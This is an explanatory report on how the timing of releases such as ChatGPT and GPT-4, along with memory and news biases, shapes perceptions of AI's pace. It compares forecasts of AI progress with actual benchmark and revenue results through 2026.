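# Whether the timing of public attention distorts how fast AI seems to progress, and how to correct for it

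## The releases that formed the public's sense of pace

Public interest in AI rose sharply at the end of 2022, and a person's sense of how fast the technology improves depends partly on when they started watching it. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 14 March 2023 it released GPT-4, which paying users could use in the same chat window. Anyone who tried both as they came out could compare two systems released 104 days apart, and GPT-4 was clearly better.

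GPT-4 was a good deal better than GPT-3.5, the model underneath ChatGPT, though not on every task or user prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the two on exams and benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, scored the same way for every model. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3.5 got 70.0% right and GPT-4 got 86.4%. On a simulated American bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th percentile of human test takers and GPT-4 around the 90th. But the two models got the same mark in the writing part of the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to graduate school, and both ranked in the bottom 5% on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. OpenAI also showed people pairs of answers to 5,214 user prompts without telling them which model had written which, and they preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the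 prompts.

The 104 days are a poorer guide to speed, because both models already existed when ChatGPT launched. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document about the model's risks, dates the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022. This report therefore distinguishes perceived pace, which is how fast a person or the public believes AI is improving, from underlying pace, which is the rate at which the best available systems improve on a stated measure over a stated period.

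### The chronology from GPT-2 to the end of 2026

ChatGPT came well into a line of large language models. A developer first trains such a model to predict the next word in a great mass of text, and usually trains it further on people's ratings of its answers. The main releases up to the start of December 2026 were these:

| Date | Release | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Wrote coherent paragraphs consistently |
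| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT | A version of GPT-3 that followed plain instructions |
| March 2022 | First GPT-3.5 models | For developers; ChatGPT came out of this series |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 in a free chat window |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | Got better answers by working through a problem in steps |
| September 2024 | o1 (preview version) | OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which spends longer on a problem before answering |
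| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Could handle 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, against 33,000 for GPT-4 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | State of the art in coding, computer use, cybersecurity and science, by OpenAI's account |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Opened the Gemini 4 series |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking |
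| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Google's model for long projects and research |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Stronger than GPT-6 Astra at professional tasks and cheaper, by OpenAI's figures |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | Near-frontier ability at higher speed |

The descriptions of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 follow Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, which summarised those given by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The November dates come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

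The releases were very unevenly spaced. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a newsletter article from the weeks after GPT-5 came out, counts 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 29 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. By the autumn of 2026 the gaps had shrunk to weeks or days. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper article, counts 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 in the year up to 18 November, 14 of them from OpenAI.

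Version numbers don't help much in reading this list. A model generation is a developer's numbered major version, such as GPT-3, GPT-4 or GPT-5, and the developer decides when to change the number, so a generation isn't a reliable unit of time or ability. GPT-6 Astra came out eight weeks after GPT-5.6, according to the dated list of releases on OpenAI's website, but Greg Brockman, the company's president, called it a "generational leap", as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported. He may well have been right about the model. But OpenAI could also have given the name GPT-5 to the second reasoning model it announced in December 2024, as Obsolete suggests, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would then have taken 21 months instead of 29.

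### When the models existed and when people noticed them

A model's release lag is the time between the end of its training and its release to the public. For GPT-4 it was about seven months, partly because OpenAI spent six months making the model safer and bringing its behaviour closer to what users and the company wanted (OpenAI, *GPT-4*, 2023). The GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). Developers could use the first models of that series from March, but most people first encountered it eight months later.

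The distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 thus depends on which events one counts from:

- from the launch of ChatGPT to the launch of GPT-4, three and a half months;
- from the end of one model's training to the end of the other's, roughly half a year;
- from the first GPT-3.5 models for developers to the launch of GPT-4, twelve months.

Both alternative intervals are longer than the one ChatGPT users saw, and one is about twice as long as the other. The training dates are less exact than they look. OpenAI kept improving GPT-4 after August 2022, partly with feedback from ChatGPT's users, so the model released in March 2023 differed slightly from the one that had "finished training". Some development therefore did take place between the two launches, but it accounted for only a small part of the difference between the models.

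ChatGPT also shows that a system can be available long before its attention date, the day it becomes widely noticed. GPT-3 got plenty of press in 2020, but Thompson (2022) estimates in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* that it took up to two years to reach a million users. ChatGPT took five days, and reached 100 million within two months. For most of those people, the attention date of the whole technology was December 2022 or a little later, even if they had read about GPT-3.

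An observation window is the period between the first and the last system an observer compares. Someone whose window opened with ChatGPT and closed with GPT-4 saw 16 points of improvement on MMLU in three and a half months. Someone who had started with GPT-3 saw the score go from 44% to 86% in 34 months. The longer window contains a larger gain as well as more time, so one can't correct the short window just by spreading its 16 points over a longer period. A few people encountered the systems in reverse order. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to test early versions of GPT-4, and any who started that autumn will have used GPT-4 before ChatGPT.

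The public also saw only part of what researchers knew how to do. The frontier is the best score reached by any released model up to a given date, so GPT-4 did not move it until March 2023. Google's Flan-PaLM had already scored 75.2% on MMLU, more than GPT-3.5, but it doesn't count because Google published the result without releasing the model. Researchers also found ways to get better results from existing models. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% by itself and GPT-4 scored 67.0%, but researchers using the CodeT method had already got 65.8% out of GPT-3.5.

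### Three claims about the pace

People draw at least three conclusions from this history. One is that newcomers overrate the pace because they saw two models in quick succession. Another is that people who formed their expectations in those months underrate later progress because it came in small steps. A third is that progress really did speed up.

The public may overrate the speed of AI progress because of when it encounters new systems. A person with no other dates to go on will judge speed by how much changed between two systems and how much time passed between first encountering each. In the winter of 2022–23 that time was unusually short, mostly because of OpenAI's release schedule rather than its research. Anyone who then expects another such jump every few months is expecting too much.

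Following AI for longer doesn't necessarily make people calmer about its pace. The economist Tyler Cowen had followed these models since GPT-2, which did not impress him; GPT-3 intrigued him and ChatGPT impressed him very much. In January 2023, he argued in Marginal Revolution's *AI Is Improving Faster Than Most Humans Realize* that most people underestimated the pace. GPT-4 came out two months later, so the short gap between ChatGPT and GPT-4 cannot have caused his view. Others who had followed the models for as long could reasonably have seen a slowdown if they thought the steps to GPT-3 and GPT-4 were similar in size, since they had waited about a year for the first and nearly three for the second. Newcomers may also have underestimated the trend because they had not seen the progress since GPT-2.

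The claim that people underrate AI progress also starts from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Obsolete argues that these releases, coming back to back, set expectations "unrealistically high", and that the market then changed in a way that made them impossible to meet. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had no real competition and could hold a much better model in reserve. Afterwards its rivals hurried to catch up, and models came out almost as soon as they had finished training. People now compared each new model with a competitor's from a few months earlier, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with technology from before the boom. By the time GPT-5 appeared, at least 136 models had overtaken GPT-4 on one composite of benchmarks, and someone who had seen many of them released had little reason to be astonished by any single one. The usual example is the disappointed reception of GPT-5.

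Some releases really are small steps. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks with many steps, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). In *AI #197*, a newsletter from early December 2026, the AI commentator Mowshowitz called it the latest frontier model but thought it had become less useful in many ways, and he mostly kept using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A user who is unimpressed by such a release may be right about it but still underestimate the year's progress, because the two models are only eleven weeks apart. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with the best model of November 2025 might give the same user a quite different impression.

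Whether progress really sped up is a separate question from what people believed about it, and there is evidence on several measures that it did. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) points out that, on OpenAI's figures, the error in its models' text predictions has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If the acceleration is real, a person who feels in late 2026 that things are moving faster may be right. But the acceleration would not support an impression that somebody formed in March 2023 from two products, which could be right by luck.

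Some people may overrate the pace of AI progress while others underrate it, and one person can do both at different times. Imagine a user who concluded in the spring of 2023 that AI makes a leap every three or four months, which was too fast. Two years later, having seen no more leaps of that kind, the same user decides that progress has stalled, which is too pessimistic. The timing of the early releases led to both mistakes. If progress really accelerates, an estimate that was too high can also become too low. Somebody who overrated the pace in 2023 and never revised the estimate could be about right in 2025 and underrate it in 2026.

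Telling people that their impression of progress is "too fast" or "too slow" isn't much use unless the correction also gives a rate, meaning an amount of improvement per month or per year. The rate needs a named measure, because GPT-4 was a huge advance on GPT-3.5 in the bar exam but no advance in the essay paper. It also needs named dates, and it has to be clear whether they mark the end of training, the first release or the day the public noticed, because the interval between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ranges from three and a half months to a year depending on which dates are used. Finally, the rate needs a statement of its uncertainty. ChatGPT users had only two models to compare, so they could see one difference but couldn't tell how much it would have varied with another pair.

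## How memory and news coverage shape an impression of speed

Most people judge how fast AI is improving by the systems they remember, the news they have seen and a rough sense of where things are heading, rather than by dates and scores. Psychologists have found systematic errors in all of these kinds of judgment, but their studies used word lists, causes of death and rows of numbers. Applying the results to AI is an inference, and it is less certain in some cases than in others.

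### The systems that come to mind

When people can't count how common something is, they often judge by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this the availability heuristic. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate for every letter was that it appeared twice as often in first place as in third. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, and people apparently took that ease as a sign of frequency. Offering money for accurate answers made no difference.

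Another of their experiments is closer to the case of AI because it dealt with fame. People listened to a recording of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and on others the sexes were reversed. Of the 99 people asked whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Other listeners wrote down the names they could remember, recalling on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

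Availability should make progress seem faster than it was in periods with famous releases and slower in periods without them. Someone who wonders how often AI takes a big step forward will probably think first of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are famous and came out in quick succession, and this should raise their estimate of the pace. But a casual user might struggle to name three of the dozens of models released in the year to November 2026. If they take that as a sign that little happened, the year will seem slower than it was.

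The heuristic is reasonable because common things are usually easier to recall. People are also good at judging how much they could recall. Tversky and Kahneman gave people seven seconds to estimate how many examples of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could list in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the numbers people actually listed. The heuristic misleads people when something other than frequency makes an example easy to recall.

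### What the news covers

News coverage is one such thing. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to compare 106 pairs of causes of death. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents together, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members thought so. The students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma caused about 20 times as many deaths.

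To find out where such errors came from, the researchers counted the deaths from each of 41 causes that the local newspaper reported over 184 days of 1975. The newspaper never mentioned 19 of the causes, including diabetes and breast cancer, and it reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide was more common. The researchers then took two groups' estimates of the yearly deaths from each cause and calculated how far each estimate was above or below the number predicted from the cause's true frequency. People tended to overestimate the causes that had more deaths reported in the newspaper. The correlations between these errors and the number of reported deaths were 0.59 and 0.56, higher than for any of the seven other characteristics the researchers tried.

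If the same holds for technology, AI progress will seem faster when AI is in the news, regardless of how fast the models are improving. For example, progress would seem faster during a burst of coverage like the one after ChatGPT than during a year with little coverage, even if the best scores went up just as much in both.

The evidence that news has an effect is weaker than the evidence from the letter and name experiments. Lichtenstein and colleagues did not control what anyone read, so journalists and readers may have found the same deaths striking. People also didn't rely only on the newspaper, since their estimates followed the true death rates much more closely than its reports did. Somebody who uses AI every day has information besides the headlines, just as the students had relatives who had died of heart disease.

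It is also unclear whether AI releases make more of an impression when many come at once. In several laboratory experiments that Tversky and Kahneman cite, people thought a word had appeared more often when its repetitions were spread through a list than when they were bunched together. By that logic, 12 models in six weeks would make less of an impression than 12 models in a year. But Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people tended to overestimate deaths from floods and tornadoes, which kill many people at once, and they suggest that a disaster gets extra attention because it is shocking. A cluster of AI releases could have either effect, depending on whether people find it exciting or merely confusing.

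News coverage can also reinforce itself. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described such a process in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People find a belief more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then they repeat it to others. Some are persuaded because so many people seem to agree, while others go along to protect their reputation. Kuran and Sunstein relied on cases such as the alarm over buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State, not on experiments, so they did not measure the size of the effect. A cascade could spread the belief that "AI is moving impossibly fast" in one year and that "AI has hit a wall" in another. Either would make people's opinions more alike without giving them any more evidence.

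### Dates that people misplace

How fast something seems to change depends on how much changed and over how long, and people often misdate what they remember. One common error, called telescoping, is remembering an event as more recent than it was. John Neter and Joseph Waksberg (1964) studied it in interviews about what American households had spent on home repairs. Interviewers reminded some households of the jobs they had reported in an earlier interview. Households that got no reminder reported more spending, partly because they included jobs from before the period in question.

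Telescoping should usually make AI progress look faster. Someone who places GPT-3 in early 2022 will think GPT-4 followed about a year later, when the gap was almost three years. The interval seems shorter only if the person moves the older system's date forward by more than the newer one's. If they move both dates forward by six months, the interval stays the same, and only the time since GPT-4 seems shorter. People can also place very recent events too far back, which would make the latest progress look slower.

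### How people extend a trend

People who expect AI to keep improving also have to estimate how the improvement will add up. If a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, it increases by a larger amount each year, and people are bad at foreseeing this. Psychologists and economists call this error exponential growth bias.

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) showed people the numbers 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, described as a pollution index for five successive years, and asked for an intuitive prediction of the index five years after the last. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the right answer is about 22,000. Most people's answers were far lower. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, by Timmers and Wagenaar, restates the simple model that fitted those answers. If a series multiplies by e^b every year (e is about 2.718), people extend it as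 if it multiplied by α·e^(βb). Here β is the share of the growth rate that a person takes into account, and α is a tendency to guess high or low whatever the growth rate. For an accurate forecaster, both would equal 1.

For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the pollution series b is 1, so the index multiplies by 2.72 a year. A person with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 multiplies by only 1.22 a year and predicts an index of about 400. With a β of 0.04, the same calculation gives about 180, hardly more than the last value shown. The bias therefore lowers people's expectations of AI progress if the measure used really does grow by a steady percentage. The result doesn't directly apply to a test score that can't go above 100%.

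The first steps people see also affect how fast progress seems. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and another group the same time for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The median answers were 2,250 and 512, both far below the correct answer of 40,320. People apparently did the first few multiplications and extrapolated, so the group that started with the large numbers guessed higher. A person who began with ChatGPT and GPT-4 may likewise expect more progress than one who began with GPT-2, and both could expect too little.

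Long experience may not correct this bias. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* reports that people forecast exponential growth no better when they see more of the series. Mathematical training isn't a reliable cure either. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a review of the research, cites evidence of the bias among people with an advanced education in mathematics, and notes that many non-experts overrate their ability to estimate this kind of growth.

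Presenting the numbers as a falling series does help. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students series that fell by a steady percentage instead of rising. Among those who had to predict a later value, the median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter were about as accurate as the correct formula. A falling series leaves less room for error because most of the change has already happened and the answer can't go below zero. People may therefore find it easier to grasp how fast the cost of a given result is falling than how fast the results for a given cost are rising.

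Expressing growth as a doubling time also helps people estimate it. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports an experiment on the spread of a disease. When people were told that cases were growing by 26% a day, 90% of them gave biased answers, and the median answer was 15,000 against a correct figure of 999,253. When others were told that cases doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate, 67% gave biased answers and the median was 256,000. That is about a quarter of the correct figure, but 17 times the first group's median.

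### Where the effects conflict

Availability and telescoping can make past progress look too fast, while exponential growth bias makes future progress look too slow. One person can easily believe both that AI has come very far in very little time and that it can't go much further soon.

The two errors can also cancel out for a while. Suppose that a measure of AI ability doubles every six months, but a newcomer sees it go from 1 to 2 in three months because of when the systems came out. The newcomer expects it to gain another 1 every three months. Six months later, the forecast is 4, which is correct. After a year, the forecast is 6 but the true figure is 8, and after eighteen months, the forecast is 8 but the true figure is 16. The newcomer overestimated the pace at first, but the later forecasts were too low because they still assumed constant gains.

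People underestimate exponential growth that has already happened, as well as future growth. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes a March 2020 study in which participants estimated the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Someone who remembers AI this way would overrate early systems, underrate the latest ones, and underestimate the pace of past progress. Availability has the opposite effect, at least for people who remember ChatGPT and GPT-4 best, and the experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

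### What measurements of attention can show

Several kinds of data show that public attention to AI grew, and some also show how people felt about it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) summarises two studies of newspapers. Fast and Horvitz (2017) examined three decades of New York Times coverage and found that interest in AI grew after 2009 and that coverage was more positive than negative, though worries about losing control of AI had recently increased. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) used an index of anxiety about AI to compare headlines in major newspapers from before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Coverage increased after the launch and became more negative, especially in regional newspapers.

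These studies measure what newspapers printed, not how fast readers thought the technology was improving. Fast and Horvitz show that attention was rising long before ChatGPT launched in 2022, but their study ended too early to measure its effect. Sanguinetti and Palomo show how coverage changed around the launch. A newspaper may run more stories about AI because the models got better, because more people use them, or because a famous person is frightened of them. An anxious reader may believe that progress is fast, or only that present systems are already dangerous.

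Search data measure public attention more directly than news coverage does, because they record what people looked for rather than what editors chose. Google Trends, the usual source, scales interest in a term so that its highest point in the chosen period is 100. A jump in searches for "ChatGPT" can help identify its attention date. But people may search for it to find the login page, do homework or read about a lawsuit, and none of these searches shows how fast they think AI is progressing. Search interest can also fall while use increases, once people have bookmarked the page.

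*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025), a study of metaphors, is the most detailed record of what people thought of AI. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers asked 12,933 Americans, about 1,000 in each of twelve months, to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason. After quality checks, they sorted the remaining 11,790 metaphors into 20 main groups, such as AI as a tool, a brain or a thief. They also scored how human each metaphor made AI sound, by having a language model judge whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". For example, "AI is a teacher" scores higher than "AI is a library". Over the period, the metaphors' human-likeness rose by 34% and their warmth, meaning how friendly and trustworthy they made AI sound, rose by 41%.

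The public's picture of AI clearly changed in those sixteen months, after the excitement of the first launches, which is evidence against the idea that people formed an opinion in the winter of 2022–23 and kept it. But people can come to see AI as friendlier without thinking it is progressing faster. Someone could go from "AI is a calculator" to "AI is a friend" because the models had improved or because that person had started to chat with one. The survey also began two months after GPT-4 came out, so it has no answers from before ChatGPT to compare with the later ones.

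Surveys about the future are a little more relevant to perceived speed. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public how likely they thought various developments were, using 71 short scenarios. The experts consistently gave higher probabilities. They had presumably followed the field for longer, so if a late start always led people to overrate AI, the public's probabilities should have been higher. But the probability of one scenario, that AI will create many jobs, depends on much besides the pace of research. To measure perceived speed, a survey would have to ask how much a stated ability has improved since a stated date, or when it will reach a stated level. Forecasting records, discussed next, contain answers to the second kind of question.

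### When people misjudge the effect of AI on themselves

People can misjudge AI even when they have used it for hours and don't have to recall the past. In the first half of 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source software they knew well. For each of the 246 real tasks the programmers brought, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it.

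This trial measured productivity with and without the tools of early 2025, so it couldn't show whether those tools had improved since 2024, and its participants didn't give an opinion on that. A tool can get much better and still slow an expert down if it slowed them down even more before. The trial does show that people can
 have a strong impression of working faster when they are actually working slower. If somebody says "I can feel how much faster I work with the new model", that is a reason to measure their speed, but it can't replace the measurement.

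METR started another round of the trial in the second half of 2025, with newer tools. Its estimates, published in February 2026, suggested that AI sped up work, although the margins of error still included no effect. METR considered the data unreliable, partly because some programmers withheld tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, and AI may have helped most on those tasks. The slowdown measured in early 2025 is therefore not a reliable description of what the tools do now.

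### An experiment on judgments of AI's pace

The psychological experiments did not use AI, and the studies of attention did not measure impressions of speed. A survey that asked people when they first used a chatbot and how fast they think AI is improving couldn't isolate the effect of the date, because people who started in 2020 differ from people who started in 2023 in many other ways, such as their jobs and their interest in computers.

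An experiment could test whether the timing of people's first contact with a new system affects how fast they think AI is progressing. Researchers would recruit people with little experience of AI and give them all the same two unnamed systems, first an older one and then a clearly better one. Half would get the better system after three days and half after three weeks. Everyone would then estimate how long such an improvement takes to develop and when the next one of the same size will arrive. If the three-day group gave shorter times, the timing of first contact would have affected their estimates, because nothing else differed between the groups.

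That result alone wouldn't prove that anyone had reasoned badly, since people who know only when the systems arrived have good grounds to use those dates. The researchers should therefore also tell half of each group when the developers finished training both systems. If the participants who were told gave the same answers in both groups, the early mistake was only a lack of information, and publishing the dates would correct it. If those in the short-wait group still gave shorter times, their first impression had persisted despite the correction. The researchers could test the effect of headlines in the same way, by giving some participants a week of excited news about AI and others a week of news about something else.

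### A short self-check

Knowing about these effects isn't enough to correct for them. Lichtenstein and colleagues explained to one group how memorable and widely reported deaths distort judgment, and asked them not to let it happen. Across 31 pairs of causes of death, this group did no better than people who had no warning. The researchers also showed people earlier participants' wrong answers and asked for better ones. People given a full explanation of the likely errors improved on 53.8% of the answers, and people without it improved on 52.4%.

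Two methods have reportedly worked better elsewhere: having people list specific examples before they estimate how common something is, and breaking a hard question into easier ones. The following questions apply both methods to AI. They work best if you write down your answers before looking anything up.

- **When did I begin to look?** Write down the month and the system, and how long it was before a clearly better one came along. For anyone who started with ChatGPT, that first wait is a poor guide to speed.
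- **Which systems do I remember?** List them with their dates, then compare the list with a dated chronology. Missing systems show where memory has made a period look empty, and wrong dates show where it has stretched or squeezed one.
- **What did I never see?** This includes models that only paying users or developers could try, and also tasks that one never gives to AI. A person who uses it only for letters won't notice an improvement in programming. The opposite mistake is to see only the impressive examples that other people share and none of the failures.
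- **What was my baseline?** Write down which older model the newest one is being compared with, and when that one came out. A starting point can pull an estimate even when it comes from somebody else. When Lichtenstein and colleagues told one group that 50,000 Americans a year died in motor accidents and another that 1,000 died by electrocution, both figures were about right, but the first group gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes of death.

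## What people expected, compared with what happened

People seldom write down how fast they think AI is improving, but some write down what they expect it to do by a certain date, which anyone can check later. If the release of GPT-4 soon after ChatGPT made progress look faster than it was, forecasts from the following years should have predicted more progress than happened. Forecasts from before November 2022 provide a comparison, because ChatGPT can't have influenced them. Most forecasts on record, from both periods, predicted less than happened, though some of the best-known recent ones predicted more.

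### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest for superforecasters, people who consistently predict events better than experts and the public do. They predicted the best scores AI models would reach on two benchmarks by June 2022. One was MMLU, the multiple-choice test on which GPT-3 had scored 44%. The other was MATH, a set of high-school mathematics competition problems, of which the best model had solved about 7%. In Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* (2023), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compared the forecasts with the results. The superforecasters had expected 57% on MMLU, and the actual score was 68%. On MATH they had expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the actual score was 50%.

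The size of the MATH error was partly luck. The 50% came from a single paper, on the Minerva model, which appeared on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, although the paper mentions an unpublished result of about 20%. If the contest had closed two days earlier, the superforecasters' forecast of 13% would have been higher than the best published score.

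They may also have misjudged the test rather than the models. The MATH paper had reported that scores rose very slowly as models got bigger, and that computer science students scored between 40% and 90%, which made the problems look hard. But one reader of Cotra's article went through the problems and thought that many, perhaps most, were routine. The students had an hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand.

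Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the superforecasters had. His mid-2022 predictions for July 2023 were much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, where the 50th is his median. He made these predictions months before ChatGPT launched, so the launch can't explain the improvement.

Experts also expected too little when asked about tasks instead of scores. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning experts in 2016 and again in 2022 when AI would reach various milestones. In 2016 they were too optimistic about robots and game-playing systems but too pessimistic about language and programming. For example, they expected AI to write code for simple sorting algorithms in around 2026, but it did so in 2021. In the 2022 survey, a few months before ChatGPT, they thought it would take years for AI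 to write an essay for a high-school history class or to answer easily googled open-ended questions better than an expert. Cotra judged that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months. The claim about open-ended questions is less certain, because deciding whether a chatbot beats an expert takes more judgment than marking a maths test.

A few people predicted much of what happened. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on the scenario AI 2027, published a blog post predicting the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that he got nearly all of it right, with errors in both directions. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, three years later than it did, and he expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't happen. But he is one forecaster, picked out afterwards because he was successful, so his predictions are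 weak evidence of what people generally expected in 2021.

### How far forecasts moved when GPT-4 came out

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, can be used to compare expectations just before and just after a release. A commenter on *GPT-4: What we (I) know about it* (2023), a LessWrong forum post from the day after GPT-4's launch, read the old and new forecasts for six selected questions off Metaculus's graphs. The post's author counted four that had moved towards earlier dates.

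One would expect this if attention drives forecasts, because GPT-4 had finished training seven months earlier. But most Metaculus users had not seen its results until that week, so they also had a good reason to change their minds. The count shows which way the forecasts moved, but not by how much. The commenter thought GPT-4 showed that progress had slowed to about a third of its earlier rate.

Forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) don't appear to have returned to where they were before the boom. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* reports that in February 2026 the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. It also says that expert medians moved from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. That comparison probably mixes different groups, since 2033 is the Metaculus figure and the survey of AI researchers in the same table gives 2040.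 Two points six years apart also can't show whether forecasters overreacted in the spring of 2023 and then partly corrected.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

About two years after ChatGPT came out, the website AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, compares the 421 responses with the results. The starting scores for three of the tests below include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which raised them while the survey was open.

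| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard maths problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
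| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts look accurate for final scores but less accurate for gains, which are what matter for pace. Forecasters expected Cybench scores to rise by 27 points, and they rose by 47. On SWE-Bench Verified, they expected a gain of 16 points, and the gain was 9. Their forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right.

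Several of these errors had little to do with how fast people thought AI was improving. Some forecasters predicted low scores on Cybench because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. Some predicted high scores on SWE-Bench Verified because benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb, but the models Epoch AI had run on it had solved only 87% of the problems between them. The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure. But even if the forecasters had started from the correct $6.4 billion and tripled it, the fastest growth many of them had in mind, they would have reached only $19.2 billion.

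The participants were not typical of the public. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Nearly three-quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. One would expect people like this to exaggerate how fast AI was progressing, but as a group they didn't overestimate its abilities.

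They did overestimate how worried other people would become. AI 2027 made the same mistake, and in August 2026 its authors called public attention their biggest predictive error, although they also wondered whether they had chosen the right survey to measure it.

Forecasts for 2026 seem to have underestimated progress even more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it the most, and the general public also expected too little. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies mostly expected slightly too much. Benjamin Todd isn't neutral, because he is partly answering critics who accused him of believing company hype, but he counts his own March 2025 forecasts among those that were too low. Similarly, *Hurtling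 through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's mid-January prediction for METR's time horizon that year, the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, already looked clearly too low by early March.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

AI 2027 is the best-documented forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as a detailed story in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual pace of progress with the pace in the story for each numerical prediction. Averaged over categories such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

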